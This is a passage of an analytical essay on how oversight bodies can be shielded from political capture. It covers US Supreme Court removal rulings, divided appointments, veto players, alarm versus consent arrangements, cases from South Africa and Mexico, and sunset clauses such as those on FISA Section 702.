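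The majority also held the protection itself constitutional, which the government had not disputed. It reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, whose directors the president mostly could not dismiss. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) describes the holding as a finding that the Federal Reserve exercises no executive power. Roberts, however, based his argument on the Fed's predecessors, and he acknowledged that today's central bank is far more powerful than they were. The exception is hard to extend, because an agency without an eighteenth-century forerunner cannot use it, however good its reasons for independence. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026)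 notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

*Cook* also shows how much protection depends on whether an official stays in office during the lawsuit. Cook kept her seat because a court ordered it. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement until it could decide the case. Humphrey's estate received his back pay, but that did not protect the FTC's independence in 1933. If courts can offer only money after years of litigation, a president can create an early vacancy for the cost of the official's salary.

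### What remains open

The Supreme Court did not define executive power, but said that bodies without it may keep their protection from dismissal. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which can count as help for Congress. The United States might therefore still be able to protect an auditor that only examines and reports abuses, but probably not a regulator that can order people to stop them.

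The majority also left aside specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and did not address the civil service or lower-ranking officers, whom agency heads appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad, and found it notable that the Court made no exception for civil service protections. Even if federal employees keep those protections, those who think their dismissal unlawful appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now dismiss without cause. An appeals court held this in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case the day after *Slaughter*, according to DLA Piper.

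The law firm Paul, Weiss raises another open question, whether companies can now challenge rules and penalties that these agencies issued while their structure was unconstitutional.

No statute has ever protected members of the Federal Election Commission from dismissal. Gorsuch lists the commission among the agencies whose independence rested on an understanding that presidents would respect it. After *Slaughter*, the senators' claim that the president illegally dismissed the commission's Democratic chair in 2025 looks weak.

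### Accountable to whom?

A serious argument for presidential control is that voters can dismiss a president but not a commissioner, and if the president controls the commissioners, voters know whom to blame. When power is spread over boards whose members he cannot remove, he can disown their failures and they can blame one another. Alexander Hamilton made this argument in 1788 against having several people share the executive. Roberts added that an agency shielded from the president tends to depend more on Congress, which controls its budget, and so is still subject to politics. He cited a 2001 article by Kagan, now one of the dissenters, in support.

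Humphrey's own career supports this side of the argument. Gorsuch cites a historian's account that Humphrey got his seat through party loyalty and had close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had investigated. As commissioner, Humphrey called the agency an instrument of oppression. He may have been a captured regulator, and the ruling in his favour, which established the independence of American regulators, would have protected him from a president who wanted the law enforced.

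The dissenters replied that presidents already had plenty of influence. Presidents choose new members and often the chair, they shape the budget, and they could always dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The FTC's priorities shifted visibly from one administration to the next. Sotomayor also argued that accountability is one of several constitutional values, along with stability and impartial administration, and that Congress and the president should weigh them against each other.

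Another reply, more important for oversight bodies, is that the accountability argument assumes the president wants the same things from the agency as voters do. That is plausible when the agency regulates advertising or mergers. It is much less plausible when the agency may have to investigate the president, his campaign or his donors, because the agency then answers to voters through the person it is investigating. A single vote every four years, on everything a president has done, is a poor way for citizens to tell him not to dismiss one commissioner. The majority's test does not account for this difference, since it depends on what kind of power a body exercises and not on whom it checks.

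### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the options the ruling leaves Congress. Congress could require a quorum, a minimum number of members, before an agency acts, which would let the Senate halt the agency by refusing to confirm nominees. It could require a supermajority vote within a commission, so that the president's party needs at least one member from the other side. It could require Senate consent for more posts, or add procedural duties that courts can enforce, such as public notice and written reasons. It could also take back an agency's powers, give them to other agencies or abolish the agency.

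These options can stop a commission from doing harm, but they can't make it do its job. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorums and supermajority votes may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. The Federal Election Commission's four-vote rule has already had that effect. If a commission needs a quorum, a president who wants it to leave his friends alone can now stop it from acting by dismissing members.

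Procedural duties seem the most useful of these measures for an oversight body. A requirement to publish findings, or to give reasons for dropping a case, still works when the members are loyalists, because outsiders can read the result and sue over it. That depends on someone having the right to sue and on the courts being sound. Any new law also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override his veto.

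### Protection on paper and in practice

Such rules are worth fighting over only if formal independence produces real independence. James Melton and Tom Ginsburg examined this for courts in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (2014). They compared six constitutional protections for judges with estimates of how independently judges behaved. The protections were a declaration that the judiciary is independent, long tenure, protected salaries, a selection procedure involving more than one body, a demanding removal procedure, and limited grounds for removal.

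Only the rules on selection and removal made a measurable difference, and they did so in combination. This makes sense because slow appointments protect nothing if dismissals are easy. The result also gives little reason to rely on a formal declaration of independence. The evidence is correlational, though, and countries that adopt strong rules on dismissal may already have politicians who would leave judges alone.

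In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied the same gap in central banks, comparing their legal independence with inflation in 72 countries. More legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was predicted by how often the governor changed. Argentina's governors had four-year terms by law but lasted about a year on average between 1950 and 1989. They left early because by custom they offered to resign when the government or even just the finance minister changed, so replacing them didn't require breaking the law on dismissal.

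Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may stay for decades. Causation can also run from inflation to turnover, since Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found that high inflation makes governors more likely to lose their jobs. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu improved the measure by recording whether a governor left early and whether the successor was an ally of the government. They found that higher inflation was associated specifically with early replacement by an ally. Courts and election commissions could be judged in the same way, by recording how many members leave before their terms end and who replaces them.

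### One appointer or several

The arithmetic so far has assumed that one government fills every vacancy. If it controls only a share s of the appointments, it fills about

s × N × t ÷ T

seats, and when s is below one half it never reaches a majority, however long it governs. Dividing the power of appointment is therefore a stronger protection than lengthening terms, as long as the appointers are really separate.

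In Poland, the lower house of parliament alone elects all 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal, by majority vote and for nine-year terms. At the normal rate of turnover, Law and Justice would have filled about 13 seats during its eight years in government from 2015. By 2023 it had chosen all 15 judges, partly because it had first refused to seat three whom the previous parliament had validly elected.

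Italy's Constitutional Court also has 15 judges with nine-year terms, but the president, parliament and the country's highest courts choose five each. A governing party would have to control parliament's choices and win over another appointer to get a majority.

The president, the National Assembly and the chief justice each choose three of South Korea's nine constitutional judges. When the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024 for declaring martial law, the three seats it fills were vacant. It elected three judges, but the president formally appoints all nine, and the acting president refused to sign. He used as a veto a power that everyone had taken for a formality. The Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two of the three. The system of divided appointments survived, and in April 2025 the court's eight judges voted unanimously to remove Yoon.

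Some designs bring in appointers from outside politics. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors and the president only five, as the Supreme Court recounts in *Cook*. That gave control to bankers rather than politicians, and President Andrew Jackson won re-election in 1832 after attacking the bank as a tool of the rich and vetoing its renewal. The Federal Reserve has a milder version. Its interest-rate committee has 12 votes, seven for the governors and five for the presidents of regional banks, whom the regional banks' directors choose. A US president with four loyal governors controls the board but only a third of the committee's votes. However, the board must approve the regional presidents, so a captured board could in time gain influence over their votes too.

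A law can also replace several appointers with one. Poland's judges used to elect 15 of the 25 members of the council that nominates judges. In December 2017 parliament gave itself the power to elect those 15 and ended the sitting members' terms early. Dividing appointments among several bodies takes longer to defeat than protection from dismissal, which one ruling can end, but it needs a legal basis that the government cannot change alone. Even then, appointments may deadlock, because each appointer can refuse to act.

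## Spreading control across several independent bodies

Dividing the power to appoint a body's members makes that body harder to capture. A state can also divide oversight among several bodies, so that an attacker who takes over the courts still faces an auditor, a prosecutor and an election commission. Whether this helps depends on what each body can do alone and whether an attacker can capture them all at once.

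### Counting veto players

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. To pass an ordinary law, Greece needs only its parliament, while the United States normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

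Tsebelis assumes that each player accepts any policy closer to its ideal than the present one. Suppose an auditor has a budget of 40 million euros. A president who wants 20 million accepts any figure between 0 and 40 million, and a lower house that wants 30 million accepts any figure between 20 and 40 million. Together they can cut the budget to any figure between 20 and 40 million. Adding an upper house that wants 25 million changes nothing, because it accepts every cut the other two accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". An upper house that wants 45 million rejects every cut, so the budget stays at 40 million.

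So counting institutions can mislead. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority adds no obstacle. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the government had to pass them through parliament as laws. If American parties were fully disciplined and one held the House, the Senate and the presidency, Tsebelis would count a single veto player.

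Veto players protect an oversight body by making its founding law hard to repeal. They also let it act more freely, since a divided legislature cannot easily overrule a court or an agency. But Ganghof and Eppner (2016) find that governments are more likely to weaken or abolish strong veto institutions, such as upper houses with an absolute veto, unless the institution's make-up consistently matches the government's. The vetoes most likely to survive are therefore those that threaten the government least.

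### Raising an alarm and giving consent

People use "checks and balances" for two opposite arrangements. In an alarm arrangement, any one body can expose or stop an abuse, while in a consent arrangement, every body must agree before anyone can correct the abuse. Convicting a corrupt minister usually takes consent, because the police have to investigate, a prosecutor has to bring charges and a court has to convict, so any of them can end the case. The US Federal Election Commission's four-vote rule is also a consent arrangement, between the two parties.

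Suppose there are n bodies and an attacker captures each one independently with probability p. The alarm arrangement fails only if he captures all of them, which has probability

pⁿ.

The consent arrangement fails if he captures even one, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With three bodies and p = 0.2, the results are 0.2³ = 0.008 and 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The table also includes an arrangement in which a majority of the bodies must act.

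| Number of bodies | Any one can act | A majority must act | All must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.104 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 0.672 |

With the same three bodies, correction is 61 times more likely to fail under the consent arrangement. Adding two more bodies makes failure less likely under the alarm arrangement and more likely under the consent arrangement. The political scientist Martin Landau used the first half of this argument in 1969 against reformers who saw all overlap between agencies as waste.

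The calculation leaves out mistakes and misuse. If each honest body wrongly objects to 5 percent of sound decisions, three acting independently will hold up about 14 percent. A captured body can also misuse its power to block decisions, for instance by preventing the repair of another captured body. The chance that at least one of the three is captured is again 0.488. It is therefore safer to let many bodies investigate and publish, but only a few of them block decisions. If a body must be able to stop something quickly, the law can make the stop lapse unless a court confirms it.

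### When one attacker can capture them all

The figure of 0.008 depends on the three captures being independent. They are not if the bodies share an appointer, a budget or a source of information. Suppose that with probability c an attacker captures whatever they share and gets all three bodies at once. Otherwise he captures each separately with probability q, set so that each body's total risk is still 0.2. The alarm arrangement then fails with probability

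c + (1 − c) × q³.

| Chance of capturing all three at once (c) | Any one can act | All must act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.488 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.433 |
| 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.368 |
| 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.291 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

These probabilities are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but the pattern does not depend on them. At c = 0.15, about three quarters of the benefit of having three bodies instead of one is lost. Adding more bodies with the same weakness cannot bring the risk below c. The consent arrangement improves as c rises, because the bodies fail together instead of one by one, but it never does better than a single body.

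In India, one election can decide who is appointed to several formally separate oversight bodies, because the government controls the appointments. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could no longer choose election commissioners alone, and set up an interim panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice, as Supreme Court Observer recounts. Nine months later parliament replaced the chief justice with a minister picked by the prime minister. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Captive Guardians* notes that this gave the executive two of the panel's three votes, and attributes the problem to a flaw in the constitution's design more than to bad faith. The government also has two of the three votes on the panel that selects the heads of the Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption body, and it chooses the national auditor itself.

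A shared budget has a similar effect, since a finance ministry can cut funding for an auditor, an ombudsman and an election commission in the same year. The risk from shared information is easier to overlook. If three honest bodies all rely on one ministry's records, an attacker who falsifies those records can mislead all three without capturing any of them.

### Guarantor institutions

Many newer constitutions, especially in Africa, Asia and Latin America, give election commissions, auditors and anti-corruption bodies a protected place outside the legislature, the executive and the courts. The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan calls many of these bodies guarantor institutions. Each is meant to secure a particular constitutional rule that powerful people have a reason and the means to frustrate. The rule that elections must be fair needs a guarantor, while the rule that a parliamentary majority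 can pass laws does not, because the majority will insist on it.

Khaitan argues that the three traditional branches cannot do this work alone. Governments and their majorities lack the will to enforce limits on their own power. Courts can declare that an election was unfair, but they have no staff to run one. A guarantor therefore needs staff who can act as well as the authority to rule. It must be expert, independent of those who want to break the rule, and accountable to those who want it kept, such as opposition parties. He also recommends entrenching both the rule and the body, since a government that cannot repeal the rule may abolish the body instead.

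The American scholar Mark Tushnet calls such bodies a fourth branch of government and focuses on those that protect constitutional democracy. Khaitan's category is wider and includes the council that guards the Islamic character of the Iranian state. Under his definition, a guarantor can be strong and independent and still protect something harmful.

### South Africa under Jacob Zuma

Chapter 9 of South Africa's constitution sets up six bodies as additional checks on government, among them the auditor-general, the electoral commission and the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in the state. They faced a severe test under Jacob Zuma, president from 2009 to 2018. In what South Africans call state capture, Zuma and his allies, notably the Gupta business family, used appointments and dismissals to place loyalists in the public administration and in state companies such as the electricity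 supplier Eskom.

In 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that Zuma should repay part of the public money spent on his private home. Parliament, where his African National Congress (ANC) had a majority, cleared him. In March 2016 the Constitutional Court held that her remedies were binding unless a court set them aside. That October, on her last day in office, Madonsela completed a report on the Guptas called *State of Capture*. She ordered a judicial inquiry and required Zuma to let the chief justice choose the judge, because Zuma was among those it would investigate. He resisted until December 2017, when a court ordered him to comply.

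The inquiry's terms of reference covered her findings on how the Guptas had influenced cabinet appointments and won contracts and mining licences, according to *The Zondo Commission* (2022), a summary by the South African research institute PARI. The inquiry worked for nearly four years and delivered its final report in June 2022. Zuma had resigned in February 2018 under pressure from his own party. *Resisting State Capture in South Africa* stresses that the country resisted capture without a change of ruling party.

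The alarm arrangement worked here. Although parliament was protecting the president and the prosecution service was ineffective, one honest investigator, backed by the courts and the press, was enough to expose what was going on. Criminal convictions need consent from several bodies and have been much harder to obtain. They can also depend on other countries. In 2023, a court in the United Arab Emirates refused to extradite two of the Gupta brothers.

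Luck played a part too. Courts repeatedly set aside reports by Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, so the investigation might have ended very differently if it had been slow enough to pass to her. It also mattered that the ANC held 249 of the 400 seats in parliament, 18 short of the two thirds needed to amend the constitution or remove a Public Protector.

### Mexico's abolition of seven agencies

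Mexico's ruling coalition had a two-thirds majority, and in late 2024 it used a constitutional amendment to abolish seven autonomous bodies: the transparency institute INAI, the competition, telecommunications and two energy regulators, and the agencies that evaluated social policy and education. International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024) reports that the coalition's stated aims were to simplify the bureaucracy and to cut costs and corruption. Critics said the change weakened checks on the government and public access to information.

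In Mexico, a constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber of Congress and the approval of most of the 32 state legislatures. The lower house voted 347 to 128 in favour. The governing coalition was then one vote short of two thirds in the Senate, according to PYMNTS's *Mexican Lawmakers Advance Controversial Plan to Dissolve Independent Oversight Bodies*, but it won there by 86 to 42, with exactly the number of votes it needed. By 10 December, 17 state legislatures had approved the amendment (La Silla Rota, 2024). President Claudia Sheinbaum's party, Morena, controlled most of them. The constitution required many separate approvals, but so many of these bodies were under the same political control that absorption left almost a single veto point.

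INAI, Mexico's federal transparency body, had ordered public bodies to release information they wanted to withhold. It was already weak because the Senate had left it without a quorum for months in 2023. Salvatierra and Guevara (2026), in *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México*, count 33 autonomous transparency bodies, one federal and 32 in the states, before a reform replaced them with more than 270 authorities. Most of the new authorities are internal control offices inside the branches of government whose records people request, so they are less independent than the bodies they replaced.

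ARTICLE 19's *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026) compares the eight months before April 2025 with the eight months after. Requests for information fell from 582,415 to 451,082, and the share that authorities dismissed rose from 1.29 to 3.62 percent. The new law lists 17 grounds for secrecy instead of 13, including a threat to "social peace", a term it doesn't define. Yet the share of requests refused as reserved information barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.39 percent.

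The comparison is rough because the new law suspended procedures and appeals for 90 days, which could explain part of the fall in requests, and because the official platform gave inconsistent totals. The figures do not yet show that authorities keep more secrets, although people who expect a refusal may have stopped making requests.

A less visible change, to the exception for corruption, may matter more. ARTICLE 19 notes that the exception now covers only corruption that someone has already established, but journalists and auditors need the records to establish it. Someone who loses an appeal within the new system can still go to court, but this is slower and usually takes a lawyer. A separate 2024 amendment made judges stand for popular election, so the government changed the main remaining outside check at almost the same time.

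### Power-sharing and democratic survival

These two cases suggest that independent bodies help as long as no single party can rewrite the constitution. *Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) tested a broader claim on the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, 37 of which broke down. It sorted 19 legal rules into three kinds of power-sharing. Inclusive rules guarantee groups a share of office, for example through reserved seats. Dispersive rules give power to regions. Constraining rules limit what anyone in power may do, for example through judicial review and secure tenure for judges.

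In simplified form, their model is

chance of surviving five years = Φ(a + b₁ × inclusive + b₂ × dispersive + b₃ × constraining + controls),

where Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Measuring the rules five years before the outcome reduces the risk of mistaking a response to a crisis for its cause. Only constraining rules had a clear effect across all democracies. The average chance of survival was 95.1 percent, and one standard deviation more of these rules raised it to 97.5 percent, which halves the risk of breakdown.

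The other two kinds mattered mainly in the ten years after a civil war. In those years, inclusive rules helped democracy survive, while moving from low to high dispersion cut its chance of survival by about 20 percentage points. A separate measure of how far legislatures constrain the executive had no effect, and Graham and colleagues conclude that veto players in general are not what protects democracy.

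This evidence is stronger for protecting courts than for protecting auditors. Graham and colleagues name election commissions as constraining institutions, but their index includes neither commissions nor auditors, though it does include protection of religious freedom and bans on ethnic parties. The effect was clearest for military coups and violent protest. For takeovers by elected leaders, the main threat to oversight bodies, the effect was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

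In newer research on gradual erosion, Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in 2021 that only about one in five democracies avoids breakdown once a serious decline has begun, and that those with strong judicial constraints were more likely to avoid it. Melis Laebens and Anna Lührmann studied Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, which all stopped a decline. In each country, courts or parliaments, civil society, and rivals inside or outside the leader's party put pressure on the leader at the same time, often after a corruption scandal or an economic downturn. These three cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such pressure works, but South Africa fits the pattern.

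### Vetoes that protect harmful arrangements

Like supermajority requirements, veto points can protect an unjust status quo. The US House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and all three failed in the Senate. Tsebelis considers it a tautology that anyone who dislikes the status quo will dislike stability, and is surprised how often people forget it.

*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* disputes the usual view that countries with more veto players adapt less well, arguing that politicians who expect to bargain for years can avoid paralysis by trading concessions over time. This is plausible where parties trust each other to keep a deal, but attacks on oversight bodies tend to come after that trust has broken down.

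A better reply is to use vetoes sparingly. A constitution can require wide agreement to abolish a court and still let a simple majority outlaw lynching. Bodies that can only investigate and publish cannot block change, although a government can ignore their findings. Neither answer helps when the protected body is the harmful arrangement. An expiry date would help in that case, because a veto would then block the body's renewal instead of its abolition.

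### Other levels of government and bodies beyond the state

Duplicating a check at another level of government helps only if the second body can act against the same abuse. When the US Federal Trade Commission is inactive, state attorneys general can sue many of the same companies under their own consumer protection laws. But state election agencies cannot replace the Federal Election Commission, because federal law governs the financing of federal campaigns. The levels must also be legally separate. In Mexico, a single amendment removed the federal transparency body and all 32 state ones.

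International bodies have different appointers and budgets from national ones, so a national government finds them harder to capture, but their own voting rules can still stop them from acting. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, sanctions against a member that seriously breaches the union's values first require all the other governments to agree that the breach exists. If each of the 26 other governments had an independent 5 percent chance of siding with the accused, the procedure would fail 74 percent of the time. In practice, Poland and Hungary promised to protect each other. A newer rule lets a qualified majority of governments withhold EU money when weak legal safeguards put it at risk, and in December 2022 they used it to suspend about 6.3 billion euros for Hungary.

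An outside body may also need the consent of the government it investigates. From 2007 a commission backed by the United Nations helped Guatemalan prosecutors pursue corruption, and its work led to President Otto Pérez Molina's resignation in 2015. It then investigated his successor, Jimmy Morales. The commission's mandate needed regular renewal. Morales refused to extend it, and the commission closed in September 2019.

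## Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a statute, a power or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Guatemala's president Jimmy Morales could get rid of the commission investigating him just by letting its mandate run out, and a sunset clause creates the same opportunity by law. Some clauses apply to a single law, while general sunset laws require a legislature to review and reauthorise its agencies on a schedule, as Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) explains. Sunset clauses make an institution harder to keep, unlike supermajorities, staggered terms and veto points, which make it harder to change.

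### When nobody acts

In the United States, repealing a law normally requires the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, just as passing one does. Politicians who want to abolish an agency created by Congress therefore normally need all three to agree.

| | Permanent agency | Agency with an expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If nobody acts | It continues | It ends |
| To end it, opponents need | House, Senate and president | Any one of the three |
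| To keep it, supporters need | Any one of the three | House, Senate and president |

An expiry date doesn't change the procedure for passing a law, but it makes the law lapse unless it is renewed. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) recounts how Elbridge Gerry argued for this in the First Congress. Some members thought a new tariff law needed no expiry date because a later Congress could always repeal it. Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison also wanted an expiry date, and his proposal won.

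If each of the three is hostile to the agency with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that opponents can end a permanent agency is h³, and the chance that they can end an expiring one at its deadline is 1 − (1 − h)³. With h = 0.2 these come to 0.008 and 0.488, the same figures as for three oversight bodies when any one can act and when all must act. Repeated deadlines add to the danger. An agency survives k renewals with probability

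(1 − h)³ᵏ,

so even if h is only 0.05, its chance of surviving five renewals is about 46 percent. Real hostility tends to persist and to spread across institutions together, which makes the true odds somewhat better than this.

Congress's 1994 ban on assault weapons was set to expire after ten years. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, and in March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add one to a bill, but the bill then failed. The House leadership held no vote on an extension, and the ban expired that September. Without the time limit, the ban's opponents would have had to pass a repeal, which they might never have managed.

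Early American central banks also lapsed when their charters were not renewed. The First Bank of the United States had a twenty-year charter and closed in 1811, after the House shelved its renewal by one vote and the vice president broke a tie against it in the Senate. Congress passed a renewal for the Second Bank in 1832, but Andrew Jackson vetoed it. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also started with twenty-year charters. Congress made those charters permanent in 1927; otherwise, they would have come up for renewal during the Great Depression.

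### Who loses when something lapses

The US constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. In 1787 Alexander Hamilton argued that this rule would make legislators debate the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents, which would give the opposition a chance to raise the alarm. Gersen wonders why Hamilton thought a later Congress would fail to repeal a plainly bad law. Part of the answer is that a president who wanted to keep the army could veto the repeal (see the table above).

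An expiry date restrains the army because whoever wants to keep the power has to ask for it again. But when an oversight body has an expiry date, its supporters have to ask for its renewal, and the people it checks lose nothing if it lapses.

The American independent counsel had this weakness. A 1978 law let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor to investigate senior officials, but it expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. Republicans blocked renewal in 1992 because they were angry at Lawrence Walsh's long investigation of the Iran-Contra affair under President Reagan. Congress revived the office in 1994. After Kenneth Starr investigated President Clinton, few people in either party still wanted independent counsels, and the law expired for good in 1999. Many lawyers thought this a good result, because the prosecutors had no fixed budget or deadline and answered to almost nobody.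 They may have been right, but the clause would have ended an office that had done nothing wrong just as easily, since both parties had by then had a president investigated.

Opponents can often use a sunset clause to weaken an oversight body without letting it expire. Suppose a regulator can impose fines of up to $10 million and its mandate is about to end. Opponents who control the Senate offer to renew it with a limit of $1 million. Its supporters would rather have a weak regulator than none, so they accept. If the mandate were permanent, they could refuse and keep the old limit. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out the general rule that the worse the outcome for voters when a proposal fails, the more the person who controls the proposal can get.

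Politicians can hold up a body's renewal to win a demand that has nothing to do with the body. In 2017 the law authorizing the Texas Medical Board, which licenses and disciplines doctors, was about to expire. No leading politician wanted to abolish the board, but Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, held back the renewal to force a special session on property taxes and on which toilets transgender people may use. He got the session, and the legislature renewed the board there, but the toilet bill failed.

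The people who write a sunset clause can choose an expiry date that suits them. The Sedition Act of 1798, which the governing Federalists used to prosecute their critics, expired on 3 March 1801, the last day of President John Adams's term, so his successor could not use it against the Federalists.

### Surveillance powers and the deadline of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect from US companies the communications of foreigners abroad. This includes their messages with Americans, and officials can search the results for an American's name without a warrant. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an expiry date and has fought over it at each renewal. In April 2024 a warrant requirement failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. To win over doubters, the leadership cut the extension from five years to two.

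Congress postponed the next deadline, in April 2026, with short extensions. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), a campaign piece for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, describes this as months of delay and urges legislators to refuse any renewal without a warrant rule. In June another temporary extension failed, with members of both parties against it (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the vote had become caught up in a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies in the meantime. The authority lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

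Collection did not stop, because a federal court approves the programme once a year and the law lets collection run until that approval ends, even if Section 702 itself has expired. Companies must still hand over data, although some legislators feared that a few would go to court and stop cooperating while they waited for a ruling (McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The court last approved the programme in March 2026, so the effective deadline is around March 2027.

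In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the Section 702 authority. As of 18 November it was unclear whether Congress would attach this to the defence bill it must pass every year (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, want to settle the matter before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. Privacy advocates told Sledge that this would defy the voters (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

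The sunset clause has therefore made the government argue for renewal, but the agencies have not yet lost anything by it. Congress did restrict a related power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress agreed only after ending the bulk collection. The section expired again in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it. Without the expiry dates, opponents would have had to pass a repeal that could survive a veto.

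### The cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with the government and with each other. It resembles a protection for people who report problems more than a power over anyone. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and the protections lapsed for about six weeks. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since then. The current extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs out on 11 December 2026.

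Hardly anyone argues for abolishing this law. The White House wants a lasting renewal (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026), and banks, utilities and other industries want one until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Whether or not the provision is a good one, he can make this demand only because the law expires.

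These deadlines also affect what Congress has time for. According to Gersen, about 56 percent of committee chairs in 1992 found that laws about to expire significantly constrained their agendas.

### Can periodic review expose a captured body?

The best argument for putting an expiry date on an oversight body is that a permanent one can go bad and stay that way. If the body has to justify its renewal every few years, outsiders get a regular chance to examine it, and reformers can end it by blocking its renewal in just one chamber.

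Texas has used sunset reviews longer than almost anyone. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, set up in 1977 and made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, reviews most state agencies about every twelve years. An agency first evaluates itself. The commission's staff then study it and publish recommendations, the public comments, and the commission votes on what to propose. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) explains that the agency is abolished automatically if the legislature doesn't act. By the commission's own count, Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged or moved about 50 more.

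One review examined the Texas Railroad Commission, which critics had long called captured. The commission regulates oil and gas and no longer oversees railways. Its three elected commissioners raise campaign money from the companies they regulate. In 2012 the sunset staff recommended limits on when they could raise money and from whom. The renewal bill failed in 2013, and in 2017 the legislature renewed the commission for twelve years without those limits.

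The review exposed the problem, but the threat of abolition did nothing to fix it. No legislator believed Texas would stop regulating its largest industry, and if the state had closed the commission, another agency would have had to issue the permits oil companies need. The threat is even weaker when a captured body serves its patrons by doing nothing. If an election commission ignores complaints about politicians, for example, those politicians would be happy to see it closed.

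A sunset clause should work better against a captured body when its captors benefit from keeping it. A licensing board that keeps newcomers out of a trade raises the incomes of people already in it, and they would lose that extra income if the board lapsed. Yet Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in forty years in which a US state had stopped licensing an occupation, even though many states ran sunset reviews. A small profession will fight hard to keep its licence, while the customers who pay higher prices because of it seldom notice when it is due to expire.

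Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed, but by the 1990s several had repealed theirs or switched to performance audits, according to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Gersen attributes the states' declining interest to the time agencies spent preparing for reviews and legislators spent holding them, for few visible benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi guessed in 1982 that sunset laws had eliminated only trivial regulations that the states would have repealed anyway.

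### What the studies find

Much of the research asks whether legislators reconsider a temporary law or just renew it. Gersen used the laws passed after the September 2001 attacks as a case study. About half the powers in the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress first extended them by three months. In March 2006, after an intense debate, it made 14 of the 16 expiring powers permanent, so those 14 no longer had an expiry date to prompt another review. Gersen concluded that Congress neither rubber-stamps renewals nor reliably learns from experience. It made a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers permanent despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring.

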